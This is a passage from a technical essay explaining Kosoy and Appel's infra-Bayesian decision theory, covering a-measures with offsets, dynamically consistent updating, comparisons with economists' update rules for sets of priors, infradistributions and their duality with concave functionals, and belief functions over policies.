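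Under the maximin rule, the agent plans to always say tails. If the coin then lands heads, full Bayesian updating leaves the agent as uncertain between the two worlds as before, because heads had probability ½ in both. Saying heads yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying tails yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent, although beforehand it regarded saying heads as a mistake that would halve its guaranteed reward.

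A reader of Kosoy and Appel's essay found a small change that makes the agent reverse its plan instead of merely being indifferent. Suppose saying heads after heads yields 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Matching the coin then guarantees 0.3, still less than the 0.5 from always saying tails. But after the coin lands heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying heads and 0 for saying tails, so an agent that updates each distribution separately abandons its plan and says heads.

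Randomising doesn't solve the problem either. Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies and treat any random device as part of the environment. If the agent could instead toss a private coin of any bias, its best plan in the original example would be to say tails after seeing tails, and to say heads with probability ¼ after seeing heads. This plan would secure 0.625 in both worlds. But after seeing heads and updating each distribution separately, the agent would prefer to say heads with probability ½, and the whole plan would then secure only 0.5.

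The agent's mistake is to ignore the reward it could have received if the coin had landed tails. For an agent that says tails after tails, that branch contributes 0.5 to expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Getting nothing after heads would therefore leave the agent with a higher expected reward in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS, which is why it planned to say tails.

### Measures with an offset

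Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to record this contribution as part of the agent's beliefs. They replace each probability distribution with an a-measure, short for affine measure. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a non-negative number, here called the offset. A measure assigns a non-negative weight to each possible history, as a probability distribution does, but its weights need not sum to 1. The a-measure values a reward function f at

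m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards multiplied by their weights. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure whose weights sum to 1 and whose offset is 0. Given a set of a-measures, the agent values f at the lowest of their values.

The raw update on an observed history h keeps the weights of all histories that begin with h and does not rescale them. It removes the weights of all other histories, but adds the reward that the agent expected from those histories to the offset. If U is the agent's utility function, the update is

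(m, b) → (m restricted to h, b + the sum of m(x)U(x) over all histories x that do not begin with h).

In the coin example, suppose the agent would have said tails after tails. When the coin lands heads, each world keeps a weight of 0.5 on the heads branch. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

| World | Weight on heads | Offset | Value of saying heads | Value of saying tails |
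|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The worst values are exactly those the agent calculated before the coin landed, so it still prefers to say tails.

Finally, the agent rescales the values so that a certain reward of 0 after the observation is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. If the agent were certain to get 0 after heads, its worst-case value would be the smaller offset, 0.25. If it were certain to get 1, its value would be 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case would be 0.75. The agent therefore subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5, the difference between 0.75 and 0.25. COPY now has a weight of 1 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. In the worst case, saying tails is worth 0.5 and saying heads is worth 0.

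The weights and the offsets are both necessary. Kosoy and Appel consider an observation that has probability 0.5 under distribution A and 0.01 under distribution B. If the agent does not make the observation, it expects a reward of 0.5 under either distribution. If it does, it must choose between a safe option, which yields 0.4 under A and 0 under B, and an odd option, which yields 0.2 under A and 1 under B.

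| Method of updating | Safe option | Odd option |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A and B separately | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keep the weights, without offsets | 0 | 0.01 |
| Keep the weights and add offsets | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The evidence favours A by a factor of 50, so the agent should mainly consider how the options do under A, where the safe option is better. Only the last method leads to that choice. Keeping the weights without the offsets doesn't help, because Murphy looks for low values and B's small weight makes its values low, so Murphy would tend to pick B, which the evidence counts against. The offsets correct this because B's is larger (0.495, compared with 0.25 for A).

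In this example the agent divides by 0.505 − 0.25 = 0.255, which is not the probability of the observation under either distribution. The divisor takes the place of the probability of the evidence in Bayes's rule, but Kosoy and Appel interpret it as the amount at stake after the observation. If nothing that happens after the observation can affect the worst value, the divisor is 0 and the update is undefined.

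### Why beliefs come to depend on plans and preferences

Bayes's rule needs only a distribution and an observation. The infra-Bayesian update also needs the utility function and the agent's plan for the branches that did not occur, because the offsets depend on both.

The agent's plan for tails can change which act is best after heads. Suppose the agent had unwisely planned to say heads after tails. The tails branch would then contribute 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those contributions included, after the coin lands heads, saying heads has a value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying tails has values of 0 and 0.75. The worst value is 0.25 for saying heads and 0 for saying tails, so the agent should now say heads. This matches the earlier table of policies, where always saying heads has a worst value of 0.25 and saying the opposite of the coin has a worst value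 of 0.

The utility function matters in a similar way. If REVERSE HEADS gave utility 1 instead of 0.5 after tails, both offsets would be 0.5 under the original plan. The agent would then be indifferent after heads, as it would have been beforehand.

Neither kind of dependence arises with a single distribution. Its one offset adds the same amount to the value of every option, and the rescaling subtracts that amount. The rescaling also divides by the ordinary probability of the observation, so the result is Bayes's rule. With several distributions, the offsets can differ, and they affect which distribution Murphy picks for each option.

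An agent that treats all rewards outside the observed branch as 0 stops caring about a branch as soon as it is ruled out, which brings back the indifference in the coin example. This treatment is simpler because the offsets vanish, and Kosoy and Appel note that it most closely resembles ordinary probability theory.

Two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if they want different things. This strengthens the earlier complaint that beliefs should reflect only facts. Kosoy has confirmed that updating a credal set generally produces a set that is no longer credal. The update also poses a practical problem, because it requires an agent to know what it would have done after every history that did not occur, which no real agent does. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the problem and describe the requirement as a theoretical gold standard.

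### The consistency theorem

Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent which updates in this way is dynamically consistent. Let h be a history that the agent might observe, and let π¬h be the part of its policy that covers everything except what it does after h. Let σ and τ be two possible continuations after h, and write π¬h • σ for the complete policy that combines π¬h with σ. V is the worst expected utility of a complete policy before any observation, and V_h is the value of a continuation after the agent has updated on h, using U and π¬h. The theorem is that

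V_h(σ) > V_h(τ) exactly when V(π¬h • σ) > V(π¬h • τ),

and the same holds with "equal to" or "less than" in place of "greater than". The agent therefore never regrets in advance what it will prefer later, provided that it keeps the rest of its policy fixed.

The proof rests on an equation that connects the two values:

V(π¬h • σ) = c + P × V_h(σ).

Here c is the value the policy would have if all rewards after h were 0, and P is the divisor from the rescaling step. Both depend on the plan for other histories but not on the continuation, and P is positive whenever the update is defined. So if one continuation has a higher value than another after the update, the policy that includes it also has a higher value before the update. In the coin example, c is 0.25 and P is 0.5. Saying tails gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and saying heads gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, as in the table of policies.

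The consistency is partly built in, because the rule defines the updated values by rescaling the old ones. The more substantial result is that updating a well-behaved set of a-measures gives another well-behaved set, so the agent can discard its old beliefs and update the new ones when the next observation arrives. Kosoy and Appel also prove that updating on two observations in succession gives the same result as updating on both at once, as long as the agent uses the same utility function and plan throughout.

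### Earlier rules for sets of priors

Economists had worked on this problem for decades. Hanany and Klibanoff compare the older rules using a version of another Ellsberg urn. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent's set contains the measures that give black probability ⅓, red a probability α between ¼ and 5/12, and yellow the remaining ⅔ − α.

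The agent bets on either black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 regardless of the bet.

| Payment for yellow | Worst expected payout, bet on black | Worst expected payout, bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | ¼ |
| 1 | 7/12 | ⅔ |

The agent prefers to bet on black if yellow pays nothing and on red if yellow pays 1. In each case it prefers the bet whose odds it knows. Now suppose the agent chooses only after someone draws a ball and tells it that the ball is not yellow. Both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so this news should not change the agent's preferences.

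With full Bayesian updating, the probability of black after the news ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. In the worst case, a bet on black is then worth 4/9 and a bet on red 3/7, so the agent bets on black in both versions. This breaks its plan for the version in which yellow pays 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a maximum likelihood rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes's rule to those. In the urn, "not yellow" is most probable when α is 5/12. Black then has probability 4/9 and red 5/9, so the agent bets on red in both versions, which breaks its plan for the version where yellow pays nothing.

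Both rules fail because the two versions offer the same bets on red and black once yellow is ruled out. Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that an agent that considers only what can still happen cannot choose black in one version and red in the other. To keep to its earlier plan, the agent must also consider what each bet would have paid on yellow.

Kosoy has nevertheless said that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper. Besides maximum likelihood, they consider a family of rules that fix some outcome for every excluded state. To compare two acts after the evidence, the agent supposes that both lead to this fixed outcome in the excluded states and applies its original preferences. If the fixed outcome is what the agent's own plan would have yielded, the rule is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian update, though without a-measures. Gilboa and Schmeidler, however,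 favour fixing the best possible prize, which they think suits a pessimistic agent because any news is then disappointing. They show that this choice coincides with maximum likelihood for agents that both of their theories can describe. It does not depend on the agent's plan, and in the coin example it gives both worlds an offset of 0.5 and leaves the agent indifferent. Kosoy is therefore right that the family includes the correct rule, but the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend is inconsistent, as Hanany and Klibanoff say.

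In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept full Bayesian updating but restricted it to rectangular sets. A set is rectangular if combining any member's probabilities for the next observation with any members' conditional probabilities for what follows, possibly from a different member for each result, always gives a measure in the set. Murphy's choice after one observation then doesn't restrict the choice after another, so updating doesn't make the agent forget any link between branches.

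To make its set of measures rectangular, the agent has to give up knowledge that links the branches. In the coin example, this means adding a world that behaves like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails. Always saying tails then guarantees only 0.25, the same as matching the coin, so the agent is indifferent both beforehand and after heads. In the urn example, the set would have to combine every probability of yellow with every conditional probability of black. The probability of black would then range from 7/27 to 3/7, and the agent would no longer know that exactly a third of the balls are black.

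Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set but let the agent discard some of its members when it updates, depending on its plan and the available acts. In the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep the distributions that give black a probability of at least ½ after the news, and in the other version those that give it at most ½. A probability of exactly ½ meets both conditions, but this changes if the agent is also offered a hedge that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red and leaves the payment for yellow unchanged. Before the news, the agent still prefers black in the first version and red in the second. To keep to these preferences after the news, it must give black a probability of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second, so no single distribution works for both.

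The infra-Bayesian update keeps every distribution and puts the dependence on the plan into the offsets.

| Payment for yellow | Weight on black | Weight on red | Offset | Worst value, black | Worst value, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | α | 0 | ⅓ | ¼ |
| 1 | ⅓ | α | ⅔ − α | 7/12 | ⅔ |

These are the agent's original values, so it keeps to its plan in both versions. Adding the hedge does not change the updated set. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has to consider the menu because they require its updated beliefs to be an ordinary set of probability distributions. An agent with a-measures needs only its plan and its utility function, but its beliefs take a less familiar form.

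Economists have not settled how to update sets of measures in general. Hill (2022) identifies complete ignorance and surprising events as particular challenges. For example, if an agent's set contains every possible distribution, applying Bayes's rule to each one never narrows the agent's beliefs about the future.

### Is consistency worth having?

Some readers of Kosoy and Appel's essay thought the indifferent agent was right. They argued that once the coin has landed heads, what would have happened after tails is irrelevant, and an agent should not ignore the choice at hand because its past self would object. The reader who proposed the reward of 0.1 thought saying heads might simply be the better strategy in that case. This reader also asked why the agent judges policies by their worst expected reward instead of their worst outcome. Appel answered that an agent concerned with the worst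 outcome would devote all its effort to avoiding disasters, however improbable.

Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayes's rule. If a prior is subjective, it isn't obvious that an agent must derive its present beliefs from its past ones, and some philosophers deny that it should. But an agent that could enforce its wishes on its later self would want that self to follow a dynamically consistent update rule. Kosoy added that consistency is especially useful in designing learning algorithms, because their performance guarantees are defined relative to the prior.

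This seems a fair defence, though it does not show that the inconsistent agent is irrational. In the modified example, an agent that says heads after heads earns 1 on average in COPY, compared with 0.5 for one that keeps to the plan. But switching to heads lowers the agent's guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3, so before the coin lands it would pay up to 0.2 for a device that forced it to say tails. Anyone who builds an agent for the guarantee has a reason to prevent the switch, but someone who first faces the choice after the coin has landed may not.

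Another reader imagined such a case. You are in one of two worlds and must say heads or tails, and each world rewards a different answer. You are indifferent and choose heads. A voice then tells you that the situation arose because a fair coin landed heads, and that the rewards after tails would have been those of COPY and REVERSE HEADS. Should you switch to tails, although your present options have not changed? One response was that this is a version of counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor asks you for money after one result of a coin toss and would have rewarded you after the other if you were willing to pay. Someone who would pay there has the same reason to switch here. This makes the two judgements consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who would refuse to pay.

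A reader also objected that agents with limited computing power may not need full dynamic consistency. The strongest arguments for dynamic consistency are Dutch books, which exploit an agent that returns to much the same situation with different preferences. An agent that revises its whole model of the world after an unforeseen discovery may never do this. Perhaps such an agent should only avoid losing too much through inconsistency, and spend computation on being consistent only when someone is likely to exploit its inconsistency. The reader also wanted a theory that could model humans, who are often inconsistent.

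Kosoy saw no need to weaken dynamic consistency, since the theory already satisfies it, but she expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. In environments where the agent can always return to any state, one candidate is to forget everything except the current state, which she suspected would lose little expected utility. Appel said that a good relaxation of dynamic consistency would be very interesting, but that they had not found one. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* presents an economic model of how people update that comes close to the reader's suggestion. Its decision makers switch from one prior to another within a set of plausible priors, keeping their behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible, and then apply Bayes's rule. The model accommodates most commonly observed biases in probabilistic reasoning.

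Kosoy also allows that an agent may have good reason to trust its later judgement over its earlier one. For instance, it might run a computation and learn something about mathematics that changes its beliefs about the physical world. This change follows the usual rule if the result of the computation counts as an observation, but not if one considers only the agent's beliefs about the physical world.

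The theory may not have needed an update rule. When a commentator wrote that infra-Bayesianism had to generalise sets of probabilities until a good update rule existed, Kosoy doubted that this was necessary and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. The consistency theorem supports her doubt. An agent could choose its whole policy at the start by the maximin rule and follow it without ever updating, and the theorem implies that an updating agent has no reason to depart from that policy. The update rule lets an agent work out the policy as observations arrive, instead of all at once. Kosoy has also said that it is unclear how general the sets need to be. Some of her results on learning suggest that a class narrower than credal sets may be enough.

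A more serious difficulty is that a consistent agent remains bound to its prior. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explores this problem for updateless decision theory. Suppose an agent's prior gave probability ½ to a world of lizards who reward any agent whose policy ignores counterfactual branches, but the agent finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' rewards are large enough, it will still refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging, because its policy on Earth would have affected its reward in the lizard world. No observation on Earth changes this calculation. A broad prior, which an agent needs in order to learn, is likely to contain many such worlds.

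Demski therefore considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent may ignore recent observations when it chooses a policy but must eventually take account of every observation. An imagined critic objects that such an agent is not dynamically consistent and has an incentive to turn itself into one that never updates. Demski replies that this incentive is only as reliable as the prior it is based on, and that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave its own decision rule unchanged.

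In a December 2025 comment on the essay, Kosoy agreed that an agent cannot both remain perfectly faithful to its prior and learn. To learn, it must at some point move to something like a posterior, which it cannot do if it stays tied forever to a world that did not come about. Kosoy compared this to the problem of irreversible mistakes, where an agent that relies on its prior to avoid traps must leave some opportunities unexplored. She thinks an agent should be faithful to its prior about physics but should learn about logic. She has proposed a criterion for such agents that requires their regret to vanish, and she expects it to imply something like Eventual Learning, but she has not yet proved this.

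## Inframeasures and infradistributions defined

In the coin example, the agent started with a credal set, and updating left it with a set of a-measures in which COPY had an offset. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 definitions specify which of these sets can be used as beliefs and when two of them represent the same belief.

### Why only some points matter

After the coin lands heads, two possibilities remain. A measure on them assigns weight x to COPY and weight y to REVERSE HEADS, so an a-measure is a point (x, y, b) in three-dimensional space. A reward function f is a pair of rewards between 0 and 1, f₁ in COPY and f₂ in REVERSE HEADS. The point's value for f is x f₁ + y f₂ + b.

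The update turned COPY into the point (1, 0, 0.5) and REVERSE HEADS into (0, 1, 0). The original credal set also contained every mixture of the two worlds. After the update, these mixtures form the line segment between the two points, which consists of the points (p, 1 − p, p/2) for p from 0 to 1.

We can picture x and y as directions along a floor and b as height. For a given reward function, all points with the same value lie on a sloping plane, and raising the plane raises the value. If we start with the plane far below the set and raise it until it touches the set, the value it has reached is the worst value in the set. Points above the plane at first contact do not affect the decision.

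Some points lie above the plane of first contact for every reward function. The point (1, 0, 0.8) is directly above (1, 0, 0.5) and its value is always higher by 0.3, so Murphy never needs it. Murphy never needs (0, 0, 1) either, because its value is always 1, while the value of (0, 1, 0) is f₂, which is at most 1. But getting from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) means adding (0, −1, 1), which has a negative weight and so isn't an a-measure.

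Kosoy and Appel introduced signed a-measures, or sa-measures, to include such steps. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have negative weights, provided that b is large enough to cover them:

b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0,

where m⁻(1) is the sum of the negative weights. This is exactly the condition for m(f) + b to be non-negative for every reward function between 0 and 1. The least favourable reward function gives 1 wherever m is negative and 0 everywhere else, and the condition keeps even that value from falling below zero. Adding an sa-measure to a point therefore never lowers its value.

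A point in a set is minimal if it is not the sum of another point in the set and a non-zero sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel prove that every point in a closed set is a minimal point plus some sa-measure, possibly zero. The minimal points alone therefore determine the worst value for every reward function, and so every decision. In the coin example, the minimal points are the points on the segment.

### The defining conditions

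In general, the outcomes form a space X, such as the space of all infinite histories. The value of a set B of sa-measures for a reward function f is

E_B(f) = inf over (m, b) in B of m(f) + b,

where "inf" is the lowest value or, if the set has no lowest value, the limit that its values approach from above. An infradistribution is a set that meets all the conditions below, and an inframeasure is one that meets all but the last.

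| Condition | Meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty | The set has at least one point | Gives Murphy something to choose |
| Closed | It contains the limits of its points | Removes differences that affect no value |
| Convex | It contains all mixtures of its points | Removes differences that affect no value |
| Upper-complete | Adding an sa-measure to a point never leads out of the set | Removes differences that affect no value |
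| Positive minimal points | Every minimal point is an a-measure | Ensures that higher rewards never lower the value |
| Bounded minimal points | The total weights of the minimal points have a common upper limit | Ensures that a small change in rewards makes only a small change in value |
| Normalised | E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 | Fixes the scale |

As with credal sets, adding limits and mixtures to a set changes none of the worst values, and neither does adding higher points. Sets that differ only in such points therefore represent the same belief, and the conditions select the largest of them as the standard form. Kosoy and Appel prove that two different sets in standard form always represent different beliefs, because some reward function has a different worst value in each.

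The boundedness condition also has a weaker form, which requires only that E(f) be uniformly continuous in f. Infradistributions that meet the stronger form are called bounded.

An inframeasure becomes an infradistribution through the rescaling that completes the update, which replaces each (m, b) with

(m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)).

The rescaling fails only if E(0) = E(1). Kosoy and Appel show that this happens exactly when the set has a single minimal point, which puts no weight on any outcome and so always has the value b.

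When X is infinite, reward functions must also be continuous. If X is a set of histories, this means that two histories that agree for a very long time must have nearly the same total reward, as they do if the agent discounts the future. Two measures count as close if every continuous reward function has nearly the same expected value under both. Distributions that agree for a million steps and then diverge are therefore close. This suits an agent whose hypotheses never match the world exactly, because a hypothesis that stays accurate for a long time is a good approximation.

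### The same belief as a rule for valuing rewards

An infradistribution assigns a value to every reward function, and one can treat this assignment as the belief itself. A function that takes another function and returns a number is called a functional. In the coin example, the functional is

h(f) = min(f₁ + 0.5, f₂).

This gives min(1.5, 0) = 0 for saying heads and min(0.5, 1) = 0.5 for saying tails, the same values as before.

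Kosoy and Appel prove that infradistributions correspond one to one with functionals that have four properties:

- **Concave:** h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(f′) for every p between 0 and 1.
- **Monotone:** if f is at least as high as f′ on every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(f′).
- **Uniformly continuous:** small changes in f make small changes in h(f), with the same tolerance everywhere.
- **Normalised:** h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

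This is a case of Legendre-Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis that translates between a curved surface and the planes that touch it. The set recovered from the functional h consists of all sa-measures (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every f.

We can check this with the coin example. Take a measure with weight p on COPY and 1 − p on REVERSE HEADS. The smaller of two numbers is never more than a weighted average of them, so

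min(f₁ + 0.5, f₂) ≤ p(f₁ + 0.5) + (1 − p)f₂ = m(f) + p/2.

The functional therefore exceeds m(f) by at most p/2, with equality when f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0.5. The smallest permitted offset is p/2, which gives back the points (p, 1 − p, p/2) on the original segment.

An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which h is linear, so that the value of a mixture always equals the mixture of the values. Kosoy and Appel think this is why so many concepts of probability theory have counterparts for infradistributions. They also found that proofs that took pages with sets took only a few lines with functionals.

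### Concavity as risk aversion

Concavity means that an agent values a hedge at least as highly as the average value of its parts. In the coin example, evenly mixing the rewards for saying heads and for saying tails gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. The mixture has a value of 0.5, while the two separate values average only 0.25.

Kosoy describes the duality as a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory. Any cautious rule for valuing rewards that has the four properties is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of a-measures. Some familiar rules lack some of these properties. For example, an investor who subtracts twice the variance from the expected reward would value a free 10% chance of winning 1 at 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08, less than the 0 they would assign to winning nothing. This rule isn't monotone, so no infradistribution reproduces it.

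Kosoy illustrated the difference that general a-measures make with a bet. An agent has $0.50 and can stake any part of it, at even odds, on whether an outcome will be 0 or 1. With a credal set, the worst expected wealth changes in a straight line with the stake on either outcome, so staking either everything or nothing is always optimal. Now suppose the agent's set is built from two a-measures without offsets, one with weight 3 on outcome 0 and the other with weight 1 on outcome 1. If the agent stakes s dollars on outcome 1, the value is

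min(3 × (0.5 − s), 0.5 + s).

This is highest at s = 0.25, where both terms equal 0.75, so the agent stakes half its money. The weight of 3 is not a probability, and it is hard to say what evidence would lead an agent to adopt it. The duality guarantees that some set fits any such pattern of caution, but not that the evidence supports that set.

### Crisp sets and what updating does to them

An infradistribution is crisp if each of its minimal points has total weight 1 and offset 0. Crisp infradistributions are the credal sets of the earlier sections. Under a crisp belief, halving all the rewards halves the value, and adding a constant to all the rewards raises the value by that constant.

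Before the coin landed, the agent's belief was crisp because it contained only the distributions for COPY and REVERSE HEADS and their mixtures. The updated belief fails the halving test because the value of saying tails is 0.5, and halving both rewards leaves it at min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. No credal set can represent this belief, so an agent that updates consistently needs the more general sets even if it begins with ordinary distributions.

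Between crisp and fully general infradistributions are three kinds that each keep part of the simpler structure.

| Minimal points | Effect on values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every offset is 0 | Halving the rewards halves the value | The bet with weights 3 and 1 |
| Every total weight is 1 | Adding a constant to the rewards adds it to the value | The updated coin example |
| Weight and offset always sum to 1 | Halving every shortfall from reward 1 halves the value's shortfall from 1 | A crisp set updated as if all other branches would have yielded 1 |

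An infradistribution with any two of these properties also has the third and is crisp.

The last kind gives an infra-Bayesian version of Halpern and Leung's weights. Suppose the robot starts with a credal set containing both hypotheses about the cupcakes, updates it on the passer-by's report, and assumes that it would have received a reward of 1 without the report. The hypothesis that one cake is broken then has weight 1 and offset 0, and the hypothesis that ten are broken has weight 0.39 and offset 0.61. Halpern and Leung's rule assigns the same weights, but the offsets let the robot combine them with maximin instead of regret.

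### Mixing hypotheses and joining them

An agent can combine several infradistributions in two ways, depending on whether it has probabilities for them. If it gives hypothesis i a prior probability ζᵢ, the value of a reward function is the average

h(f) = Σᵢ ζᵢ hᵢ(f).

In terms of sets, Murphy picks a point from each hypothesis, and the prior fixes the proportions in which these points are mixed. This is why the agent assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. With infinitely many hypotheses, the mixture is a bounded infradistribution only if the average of their weight limits is finite.

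If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, it takes the union of the hypotheses' sets and puts the result back in standard form. Murphy then chooses the hypothesis as well, so the value of f is the lowest of the hᵢ(f).

Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. For a single toss, an agent with an equal prior over the hypotheses mixes them and gets the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, while an agent without a prior joins them and gets the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.40 to the first agent and $0.20 to the second. A bet that pays $1 on tails has the same two values.

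### The analogue of Bayes's theorem

Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Bayes's rule for mixtures of infradistributions. Let g be the reward the agent would have received without the observation, and let Pᵢ be the divisor from the rescaling step under hypothesis i:

Pᵢ = (value if the reward after the observation is 1) − (value if it is 0),

with the reward equal to g in all other cases. If Hᵢ|o is hypothesis i after an update on observation o, the updated mixture is

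Σᵢ ζᵢPᵢ(Hᵢ|o) / Σᵢ ζᵢPᵢ.

The agent can therefore update each hypothesis separately and then reweight it by Pᵢ, the gap between the best and worst values attainable once the observation has occurred. For a single distribution μ, Pᵢ is the ordinary probability μ(o), and the formula is Bayes's theorem.

For a credal set the gap differs from a probability, and a simple case shows how. Suppose the agent would have received a constant reward c without the observation, and the set's members give the observation probabilities from p_low to p_high. The value with reward 1 after the observation is c + (1 − c)p_low, because Murphy makes the favourable observation as unlikely as possible. With reward 0 it is c(1 − p_high), because Murphy makes the unfavourable one as likely as possible. The gap is

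P = (1 − c) p_low + c p_high.

In the earlier example with distributions A and B, the observation had probability 0.5 or 0.01 and c was 0.5, so the divisor was 0.255. If a rival hypothesis with the same prior is a single distribution that gave the observation probability 0.51, the set containing A and B ends up with weight 0.255/(0.255 + 0.51), or one third, and the rival with two thirds.

These gaps do not add up the way probabilities do. If a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the gaps for heads and tails are both 0.2 when c is 0 and both 0.8 when c is 1.

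A hypothesis under which no choice matters any more has P = 0. Updating it alone would require dividing by zero, but in a mixture it receives no weight. The agent can therefore still update as long as its choices matter under at least one of its hypotheses. The meteor hypothesis had no influence earlier because it added the same amount to every option, whereas here the hypothesis drops out of the updated belief.

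A hypothesis can also drop out when the evidence does not count against it. If a hypothesis leaves the probability of an observation completely open, from 0 to 1, its gap equals c. If the agent would have received 0 without the observation, the hypothesis drops out, even though some of its members predicted the observation with certainty. If the agent would have received 1, the hypothesis keeps as much weight as if all its members had predicted the observation with certainty. The weights after an update therefore depend partly on what the agent would have received without the observation, and they are not the agent's confidence that each hypothesis is true.

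### Which policies an infradistribution can justify

The complete class theorem is a classical result in statistics. It assumes finitely many states of the world, each of which produces observations with known probabilities. A policy picks an action for each observation, so it has an expected payoff in each state. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem shows that if agents may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected payoff under some prior.

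Without randomisation the theorem fails. Consider three policies in a world with two states.

| Policy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Value under min(f₁, f₂ + 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Timid | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal. A Bayesian prefers the medium policy to the timid one only if state 1 has a probability above ½, and to the bold one only if that probability is below 3/7, so no prior makes the medium policy best. No credal set makes it best either. Each policy yields more in state 1, so Murphy always picks the distribution that makes state 1 least likely, and the agent chooses as a Bayesian with that distribution would. The infradistribution in the last column, which gives state 2 an offset of 0.3, favours the medium policy.

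Kosoy and Appel prove that such an infradistribution exists for every Pareto-optimal policy in this setting, and that it ranks the policy strictly above any other with different payoffs. Let F(s) be the chosen policy's payoff in state s, and value any payoff function f at

min over s of f(s) − F(s).

The chosen policy has value 0. Because it is Pareto-optimal, any policy with different payoffs does worse in at least one state and so has a negative value. This functional is concave, monotone and continuous, and adding the highest F(s) normalises it. By the duality, the normalised functional corresponds to an infradistribution. In the example, the highest payoff is 0.6, so the offsets are 0 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2.

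The proof constructs the belief from the policy that the belief is meant to justify. The theorem therefore shows how much infradistributions can express, but gives no independent reason to hold that belief. It also depends on the ban on randomising. An agent with a private random device could choose the timid policy with probability 0.78 and the bold one with probability 0.22. Its payoffs in the two states would be 0.61 and 0.312, both higher than the medium policy's. Kosoy has pointed out that when the agent has random bits that the environment can't predict, an infra-Bayesian policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game against Murphy. The policy is then a best response to Murphy's strategy, so some Bayesian could have chosen it. The reverse does not hold, because many best responses are not equilibrium strategies.

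Kosoy and Appel conjectured a stronger result about whole rankings of policies. It concerns rankings with a convexity property: if several policies all rank above π, and a policy π′ does at least as well in every state as some mixture of them, then π′ also ranks above π. They conjectured that for every such ranking there is an infradistribution whose values put the policies in the same strict order. Their proposed proof treats the ranking as a contour map over the space of payoffs and then adjusts the heights of the contours until the surface is concave, but they could not verify one of the technical conditions for that adjustment.

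### Notation that has changed since 2020

Kosoy and Appel now call the notation of their original essays obsolete and direct newcomers to Gelb's account. They dropped sa-measures first. These had been necessary because rewards could not exceed 1, so the point (0, 0, 1) could never have a lower value than (0, 1, 0). Appel recalled that the two changed their minds about three times over which points upper-completeness should add. A later version allows any bounded reward function, with positive or negative values. Increasing a point's offset is then the only change that never lowers its value, whatever the reward function, so a-measures are enough. This version also covers outcome spaces that are not compact, such as the natural numbers, but it needs an extra condition that keeps nearly all the weight within a compact region.

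The 2020 essays also defined beliefs for partly specified policies, with a long list of conditions to keep them consistent. Appel later called the essay containing this material somewhat embarrassing and replaced these definitions and conditions with a single function from complete policies to inframeasures. More recent work often replaces rewards and offsets with losses and supracontributions, which are sets of measures with total mass at most 1.

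## Beliefs about a world that responds to the policy

An infradistribution assigns a value to every reward function, but the histories that can occur also depend on what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe a hypothesis about the world by a belief function Θ, which assigns a set of a-measures over histories to each policy. The set Θ(π) contains the possibilities that the agent allows for if it follows the policy π. The value of the policy is the worst value in its own set,

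V(π) = inf over (m, b) in Θ(π) of m(U) + b,

where U is the agent's utility function. The agent follows the policy for which V is highest.

An ordinary environment gives a belief function in which every set is built from a single distribution. For the bird with two levers, the policy π of starting on Lever 2 and leaving after an empty try produces four histories with known probabilities, and Θ(π) contains only that distribution.

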